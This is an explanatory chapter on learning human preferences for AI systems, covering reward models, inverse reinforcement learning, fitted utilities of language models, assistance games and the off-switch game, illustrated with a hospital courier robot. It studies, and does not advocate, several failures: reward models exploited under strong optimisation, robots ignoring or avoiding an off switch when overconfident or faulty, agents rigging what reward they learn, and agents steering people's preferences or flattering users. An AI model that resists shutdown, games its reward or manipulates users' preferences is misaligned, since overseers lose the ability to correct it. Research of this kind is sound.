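The differences add up, so a designer can test the model's predictions. If a nurse chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the model predicts that she will choose A over C 90% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and who is answering doesn't matter. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

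These scores measure how consistently people choose, so they are not necessarily utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Suppose nurses mark "on time" as better than "late" 75% of the time, and "late" as better than "lost" 99% of the time. The differences in score are 1.10 and 4.60, which would put L, the utility of a late sample, at 4.60/5.70 = 0.81. But nurses who hardly mind a delay may still mark "on time" as better 99% of the time, because the comparison is easy. The same calculation then gives L = 0.5. If a planner will use the scores to weigh risks, the designer should include some gambles among the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns against reading a learned score as an absolute utility.

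### Fitting a reward model

A program can store a separate score for each of three outcomes, but not for every possible video of a robot or paragraph of text. A reward model is a neural network that learns to calculate a score from a description of an outcome, so it can also score outcomes that nobody has compared.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used reward models to train programs on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time:

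1. The program acted in its environment and learned to maximise the reward that the network predicted.
2. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one.
3. The network adjusted its scores to fit all the comparisons so far.

In the third process, the network's error on each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability it assigned to the person's choice. Suppose it scores delivery A at 0.2 and delivery B at 0.5, and a nurse prefers A. The network assigns her choice a probability of 43%, so its error is 0.85. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If A ends up 0.3 ahead, the probability rises to 57% and the error falls to 0.55. Because the network calculates every score from the same weights, training on this comparison also changes the scores of similar deliveries.

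People typically answered each question in three to five seconds and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one mistaken answer on an obvious pair can distort the scores. If two clips differ by 8, the formula gives the wrong choice a probability of 0.03%, and the error is 8. With the assumption, the probability is just over 5% and the error is about 3. When people called two clips equally good, the program recorded a 50% preference for each. When they said they couldn't compare the clips, it dropped the pair. The network still scored both clips, so it ranked them even though the person had declined to.

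Developers now use much the same method to train language models. They collect prompts with two or more answers to each, and get labels from paid annotators, experts, another AI system or a program that checks the answer. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this number usually comes from the last token of the answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry error the default objective for fitting the reward model.

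The finished reward model can improve a language model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward model is the standard approach, but some recent methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. Others use a language model to judge the answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives such judges written guidance on what to look for.

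An annotator's labels can reflect her beliefs as well as her preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. She may want true answers and not know that this one is false, but the reward model learns to give confident falsehoods a high score.

### When people disagree

If 60 nurses always choose a prompt, warm sample over a late, cool one, and 40 always choose the reverse, a single reward model for the whole group learns a reward difference of 0.41 between the two. It would learn the same difference from one nurse who chose the prompt sample 60% of the time. A robot that maximises this reward always delivers prompt, warm samples, even to the 40 nurses who always chose the late, cool ones.

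Averaging can also produce a policy that is wrong for one group even when everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order. The average of L = 0.6 and L = 0.9 is 0.75. With a 15% risk of loss, a robot that uses this average takes the short route for both wards, and the ward with L = 0.9 loses 0.05 in expected utility on every trip.

The result can even depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the designer adds a third kind of delivery, "very late and cool", which is worse than "late and cool" for everyone:

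| Share of nurses | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | prompt, warm | late, cool | very late, cool |
| 40% | late, cool | very late, cool | prompt, warm |

If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by how often they win overall. "Prompt, warm" wins 60% of its comparisons. "Late, cool" wins 40% against "prompt, warm" and 100% against "very late, cool", an average of 70%, so it now comes first. The fitted model predicts that 58% of nurses would choose "late, cool" over "prompt, warm", but only 40% do. One could defend the new ranking as a compromise, since no one puts "late, cool" last. But the designer may not realise that she chose this compromise by deciding which pairs to show.

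*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each user. This preserves disagreement between users but requires enough comparisons from each person. If the robot serves one ward at a time, it can use that ward's model. If everyone has to share one policy, somebody must still decide how to combine the models, but they can see what each group would lose.

### How well reward models work

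The basic test of a reward model is how often it correctly predicts choices that were not in its training data. The designer should also check its probabilities. Among pairs where the model gives one option a 75% chance of being chosen, people should choose that option about 75% of the time.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder test from 1,865 prompts. In most of it, the reward model has to give the one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One set of questions has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". There, the model should put every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. These were the results for the highest-scoring model, a small specialised one, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge:

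| | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| **Average** | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Newer judges have appeared since, but the benchmark is still in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* tests its judges on most of it. The benchmark mainly measures whether a model can recognise correct answers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model can estimate how much a delay matters to a ward.

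A high score also predicts performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark scores. When they then used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. But some top-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the language model in training. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

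Accuracy on ordinary examples is no protection against strong optimisation. Suppose one plan in a thousand ends with the robot parked outside the laboratory door, still holding the sample, and the reward model scores this above every real delivery. A random pair of plans includes such a plan only about 0.2% of the time, so the reward model could still be 99.8% accurate. But a planner that searches for the highest score will choose the bad plan whenever it finds one:

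| Number of plans the planner considers | Chance that it picks a bad plan |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a large reward model that stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised against them. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, while those given by the large model rose at first and then fell. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had already reported cases of a game-playing program exploiting errors in its learned reward.

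Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, because people could mark down a trick soon after the program discovered it. A penalty for moving far from the original behaviour also helps, since the reward model is most reliable on the kind of behaviour people have compared. Even with both precautions, the designer needs people to judge some of the new behaviour directly so that she can decide when to stop training. She should stop when their ratings no longer improve, even if the reward model's score is still rising.

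### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, needs only a record of what a person did. It reverses the ordinary planning problem of finding the best policy for given rewards, using the person's policy to search for rewards that would make it the best one.

Many different reward functions usually fit the same observed choices. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so whatever the person did was optimal. Doubling every reward leaves the same policies optimal, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding certain shaping rewards does too. Early methods looked for the reward function that made the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Later methods mostly assume that people choose each course of action with a probability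 proportional to exp(value). With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Watching someone choose in several situations narrows the possible values of L. One trip by the short route at a risk of 0.15 shows only that L is at most 0.85, but a nurse who knows the risks and switches routes at a risk of 0.25 must have L = 0.75.

This reasoning assumes that she knows the risk. Suppose two nurses, Carla and Dev, both send the robot by the short route when the true risk is 0.15:

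| | Risk the nurse believes | L | Short route, as the nurse sees it | Long route | Best route at the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | long |
| Dev | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 | short |

They make the same choice, but Carla would choose differently if she knew the facts. A program that assumes she knows them will infer that her L is at most 0.85 and keep sending her samples by the wrong route.

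Observing more choices may not help. Suppose Carla thinks every corridor is a third as risky as it is. She then takes the short route whenever the true risk is below 0.30. Another nurse, Emil, judges every risk correctly and has L = 0.7, so he also switches at 0.30. Carla and Emil make the same choice in every corridor, but when the true risk is 0.20, the long route is better for Carla and the short route is better for Emil.

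Other kinds of evidence can distinguish them. The designer can ask each nurse how many trips in a hundred end in a fall, or show the nurses the accident log and see who changes route. If Carla believes the log, she will start taking the long route at a risk of 0.15, while Dev and Emil will keep taking the short one. The standard gamble avoids the problem by stating the probabilities, if the nurse accepts them.

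### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is completely general. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function and a "planner", which here means whatever turns her rewards into actions, including all her mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. All of these explanations fit Carla's choices perfectly:

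| What Carla wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Mainly safe samples, with L = 0.9 | sensibly, but she underestimates risks |
| Nothing, because her reward is always zero | by a fixed rule: short route if the risk is below 0.30 |
| To do exactly what she does | by taking whatever has the highest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what she seems to want | by always picking what is worst for her |

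Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce Carla's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour alone. The explanation that she wants nothing and follows the rule in that program adds almost nothing to it, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both her wants and her way of choosing adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite either.

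The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases as well as her behaviour. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, so a full account of their preferences would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the acceptable explanation is longer but don't prove it. Their results also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

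"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that inferring people's preferences from their choices requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when somebody is being irrational.

Most responses to the problem add such assumptions. The simplest is that people choose roughly sensibly, with random errors. This rules out the idea that nurses want to lose samples, but it fails when mistakes are systematic, as Carla's are. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in a method that starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's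 systematic errors.

Another reply is to use other evidence as well as choices, as the designer did with the accident log. Answering a question is also behaviour, so we still have to assume that Carla's answers generally express what she believes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines both replies, but studies language models instead of people. It infers the language models' preferences from how they play strategic games, using a model of random errors and occasional lapses, and compares the results with their choices in fifteen other tests.

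Despite the theorem, it can still be possible to learn preferences from choices. A courier's designer can safely assume that nurses don't want to lose samples. It is harder for her to distinguish Carla from Emil, since both are ordinary people who choose fairly sensibly. To tell them apart, she needs evidence about what they believe.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times in both orders, then fitted a model like Bradley–Terry that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

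P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' choices formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1% of sampled triples. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

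Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives in each country with a curve, a ln N + b, and compared the numbers of lives that had equal utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to differences in b. If two countries have the same a, a gap of 2.3a between their values of b produces a rate of ten to one.

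Models sometimes answered "A" regardless of which outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and treating these answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit better. But a forced choice cannot show whether a model is indifferent or unable to compare the outcomes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also lets models answer "equal" or "depends", and reports how often they do.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, reworded them or put them after long passages of computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task, having five models make the choices both in reply to a plain question and while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but exchange rates changed by a median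 factor of 2.47. In a related test on ranking countries, the context affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and the smallest model the least.

A defender of fitted utilities could reply that a model writing a video script is choosing what the presenter would say, which need not match its own preferences. This may explain some of the changes, but it doesn't help predict the model's behaviour during tasks, which is when models usually make their choices.

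Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether improving an outcome makes models choose it more often. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed on a comparison if its preference never fell as the outcome improved:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
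|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, so a score of 58.6% doesn't mean that the model chose the worse version in the other 41.4% of cases. Still, a utility function that fits one list of outcomes may fit slightly different outcomes poorly.

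In these experiments, models say what they would choose, but their choices have no consequences for them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead studies the preferences models reveal when they choose between real-world tasks, and again finds that more capable models choose more coherently. But it also reports that Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use models' preferences as incentives to work harder. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether fitted utilities affect behaviour before assuming they do.

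A designer might also use a language model to guess the staff's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such guesses in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to swap the $20 item for the $30 one. The models' answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The designer can run the same check before using a model's guesses for the courier. If the model puts L at 0.9 when asked directly but predicts that the nurses would take the short route at a risk of 0.15, its answers conflict, and the designer should ask the nurses.

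## Planning while a person's preferences are uncertain

Even after an interview and a thousand recorded choices, the courier's designer may know only that L is either 0.6 or 0.9. She could pick one value and risk being wrong. She could also program the robot to do whatever the head nurse would prefer, and treat the nurse's preferences as a fact about which the robot has incomplete information.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose objective should always be to get a person what she wants, while only its estimate of what she wants changes. For example, a robot that watches her every morning should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

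The courier then stores three separate things:

- beliefs about the building, such as a 15% chance of losing a sample on the short route
- beliefs about the nurse, such as a 50% chance that her L is 0.6 and a 50% chance that it is 0.9
- an instruction to choose whatever is best by her utilities

"Her L is 0.9" is a claim about the nurse, so it belongs among the robot's beliefs. It gives the robot no information about whether the lift is working, whereas storing a wish for a prompt delivery as a fact would affect what the robot believes about the lift.

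### Acting on the average

Suppose the robot has to choose a route now and cannot find out anything more. Let θ stand for a candidate utility function. The expected utility of an action then averages over both the outcomes and the candidates:

EU(action) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(outcome | action) × u_θ(outcome)

If the candidates differ only in what the nurse wants, we can average their utilities first and get the same answer. The robot should therefore take the short route, just as it would if it were certain that L was 0.75, the average of 0.6 and 0.9.

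Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same for rewards. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to a woman and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples, and the robot infers that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The average value of θ is then 1/6, so the robot should make 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average, while 50 of each would be worth 50.

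Uncertainty about preferences changes the plan only if the robot can still learn something by asking, observing or waiting. If the courier can phone the nurse without penalty, it can take the short route when L is 0.6 and the long one when L is 0.9. It then averages 0.875 instead of 0.85. A robot certain that L was 0.75 would have no reason to phone.

### Why the average needs a common scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms let us multiply any utility function by a positive number without changing the preferences it represents. But if we multiply only one of the candidates, the average can favour a different action:

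| | If L = 0.6 | If L = 0.9 | Average | If L = 0.9, times 10 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.85 | 0.85 | **0.85** | 8.5 | 4.675 |
| Long route | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 9 | **4.8** |

The short route scores 0.25 higher under the first candidate, and the long route scores 0.05 higher under the second, so multiplying the second candidate's scores by anything above 5 reverses the choice. Adding a constant to one candidate's scores doesn't change the choice here because it raises both routes' scores equally.

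Giving every candidate 1 for its best outcome and 0 for its worst assumes that the difference between a prompt sample and a lost one matters equally to the nurse whichever candidate is correct. It also makes the average depend on the list of outcomes. If the designer adds "the robot injures a patient" as the new worst outcome, this may shrink the differences between the original outcomes more for one candidate than for the other, and so change the choice between two routes that never injure anyone.

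The axioms don't set a common scale for the candidate utility functions, just as they don't let us compare utilities between people. A designer can choose something that probably matters about equally under every candidate, such as ten minutes of the nurse's time, and measure the other outcomes against it. She should record that choice as a judgement. If the robot can learn the person's true preferences without effort before it acts, it doesn't need a common scale because it then uses only one candidate. If asking takes effort, the scale matters because it affects whether the answer is worth that effort.

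### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

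Because the person and the robot share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches the robot what she prefers. Suppose the woman who needs office supplies has θ = 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

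Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, so the robot doesn't have to remember everything the person has done. They reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. Such problems are still very hard to solve when θ has many possible values.

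### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

Suppose the courier is considering a shortcut through the hospital kitchen. The courier assigns an 80% probability to the shortcut being worth 10 to the nurse and a 20% probability to it being worth −20, perhaps because of a hygiene problem she knows about. Switching off is worth 0.

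- If the robot goes at once, the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, the utility is 0.
- If it waits and the nurse decides correctly, the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot should wait, because the nurse will stop it only when the shortcut is bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The benefit depends on her decision giving the robot information about which it is. If the switch were operated at random, waiting would amount to choosing randomly between going and stopping, which can't be better than the better of the two.

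Real people make mistakes. If the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 1/3. As the robot becomes more confident in its plan, it should tolerate fewer mistakes. With a 5% error rate, the values are:

| Robot's probability that the shortcut is good | Go at once | Wait | Best choice | Highest error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
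|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 7.40 | wait | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.98 | wait | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.40 | go | 2.0% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 9.50 | go | 0% |

### When the robot stops deferring

The last two rows of the table show the main objection to this design. A robot that learns from the nurse becomes more confident and eventually has a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think it is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. When the robot's 99% confidence is accurate, going at once is better for the nurse on average.

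A robot that is 99% sure of a person's preferences may still be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 to a person and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about θ. If θ is 1, the person loses 50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes an average loss of 2.5, more than she can gain in all the other cases combined.

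Giving the person an off switch doesn't help if the robot is faulty, because the robot calculates that carrying on is better for her and ignores her command to stop. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply here, because it assumes the robot has the right beliefs about what she wants. A mistaken prior can cause the same failure.

Designers can address one source of the problem, which is a robot's lack of uncertainty about a person's preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if a person makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities. A reward model that outputs one number without a margin of error therefore isn't enough. Even a robot that represents this uncertainty may not leave the switch alone, however, and the analysis assumes that the person and the robot start from the same prior,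 which is unlikely in practice, according to the paper.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent the real uncertainty as accurately as possible.

Carey prefers a shutdown command that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, such as one run by a small module that engineers can check separately. In his example, the person recommends the safe action and then tells the robot to shut down if it ignores her. If the robot must obey, her payoff is 1 when it works properly and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if it can.

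An older idea is to give the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it expected to get by continuing. Carey shows that this is fragile. The robot accepts the switch if avoiding it would slightly reduce the robot's reward, but avoids it if doing so would slightly increase that reward, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts.

The two approaches seem to work best together. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept correction when it has misjudged what someone wants, and a separately checked switch protects against errors in the software that makes that judgment. Neither approach settles who should be able to use the switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests specifying the circumstances in which a robot should accept a shutdown request, which would let a designer treat a toddler's request differently from a head nurse's.

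A poor model of the person can also make her look less reliable than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare will appear irrational, because she may choose differently each time. A robot that treats these reversals as mistakes could overestimate her error rate, e, and start ignoring her off switch. Recording "I can't compare these" as a separate answer avoids this problem.

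### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

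A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One part of AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. The search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

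Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with a search for useful actions. The result built at about the same speed as real people. They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that had learned to predict human builders and afterwards to imitate an expert helper, much as developers train language models before using human feedback. With the simulated person, the results were:

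| | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation-trained assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

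These results show that a planner can be useful while it is still very uncertain about the goal. They provide less evidence about shutdown or changing preferences, because each builder had a fixed plan in view and a mistake affected only a single block. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full training on human feedback, which would be hard to apply to single moves in this game. They suggest extending their method to language models by treating messages as actions, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task was completed. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

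Later work has looked for games that are easier to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build shape A or shape B. At one point, A needs a block at the side, while B could take one either at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.25. If she puts a block at the side, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises this to

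0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns B a higher probability and finishes B. A block on top would have been even stronger evidence for B, so nothing she can do at this point will get her A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that she chooses her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so putting it at the side signals that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives an optimal pair of strategies. Critics worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. The two reply that it still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control.

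*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn over repeated interactions. It compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned.

When a robot serves several people by adding up their payoffs, those with different preferences may mislead it, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. A ward's staff could exaggerate how much they mind delays to get their samples delivered first. Fickinger and colleagues study how far this incentive shrinks when people have to demonstrate their preferences through choices that affect them, since they then lose something by making a misleading choice.

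### A planner that steers what it learns

A robot that gets more reward under one candidate reward function than another may try to "learn" the more rewarding one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The reward is 10 if the child learns to value banking and 1 if the child learns to value medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because the resulting reward of 9 is still more than the 1 from asking the father.

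They define two conditions that rule out this behaviour. One is that the learning process is *unriggable*, meaning that the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. The child's process fails this condition because asking the mother always leads to banking and asking the father always leads to medicine.

The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. The right reward function R must depend only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent can discover but not change:

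P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The process meets this condition if both parents are sure to give the same answer and the child doesn't know what it is, since asking either parent only reveals the answer.

A process can meet the first condition without the second. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The expected reward function is then the same whichever parent the child asks, but the child can still choose whose answer counts. In a simulation, a program asked the father because he was closer. Its expected reward was 5.2, but if the mother's answer was correct, it earned 2.45 on average. Asking the mother would have earned 5.0.

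The program could also avoid learning. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them, stayed officially undecided and pursued the banker's money. The courier would have similar incentives if it took L from the first nurse it asked and knew which nurses were easy to please.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, a designer could tell an agent to follow the instructions that people would have put in an envelope if the agent had never been turned on. The agent could still write its own note, but would gain nothing by it. A drawback is that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, which is hard to combine with wanting to correct the agent later.

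### When the preferences themselves change

These conditions assume that the staff's preferences are fixed. Suppose instead that ten late deliveries in a row would get the urgent ward used to delays and permanently raise its L from 0.6 to 0.9. The short route earns 0.85 on every trip. A robot that always takes the long route earns a total of 2.5 less over the first ten trips than the short route would, then 0.05 more on every later trip. If it expects to make more than 60 trips and counts the staff's satisfaction at the time of each one, it should deliberately deliver late until the staff get used to delays.

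Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases with a Markov decision process in which the reward function depends on a person's state of mind, and the robot's actions can change that state. The designer then has to decide whose evaluation counts: the person's before the change, after it, or some combination. They compare eight answers:

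| Objective | Which preferences count | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person has at each moment | protection against being made easier to please |
| Final reward | those she has at the end | every earlier objection, so it rewards influence even more |
| Initial reward | those she has at the start | room to change her mind, and possibly her later happiness |
| Natural shifts | those she would have had without the AI | any improvement on that natural course; some influence remains |
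| Constrained real-time reward | those at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | all helpful influence, and often any action at all |
| Myopic reward | her present ones, looking one step ahead | long-term planning; quick forms of influence remain |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer judges correct | neutrality, and it can still push her away from that set |
| ParetoUD | all those she could come to have; each must find the policy at least as good as inaction | most useful actions when those preferences conflict |

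Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that sticking to a person's initial preferences can be unsafe. In their example, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and an assistant encourages him. He becomes one and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original preferences.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent influence either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. In other cases, such as the late deliveries, a longer horizon makes the problem worse.

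Carroll and colleagues argue that these choices are already implicit in existing methods. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first row of the table. Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second row, which may help explain why models flatter their users.

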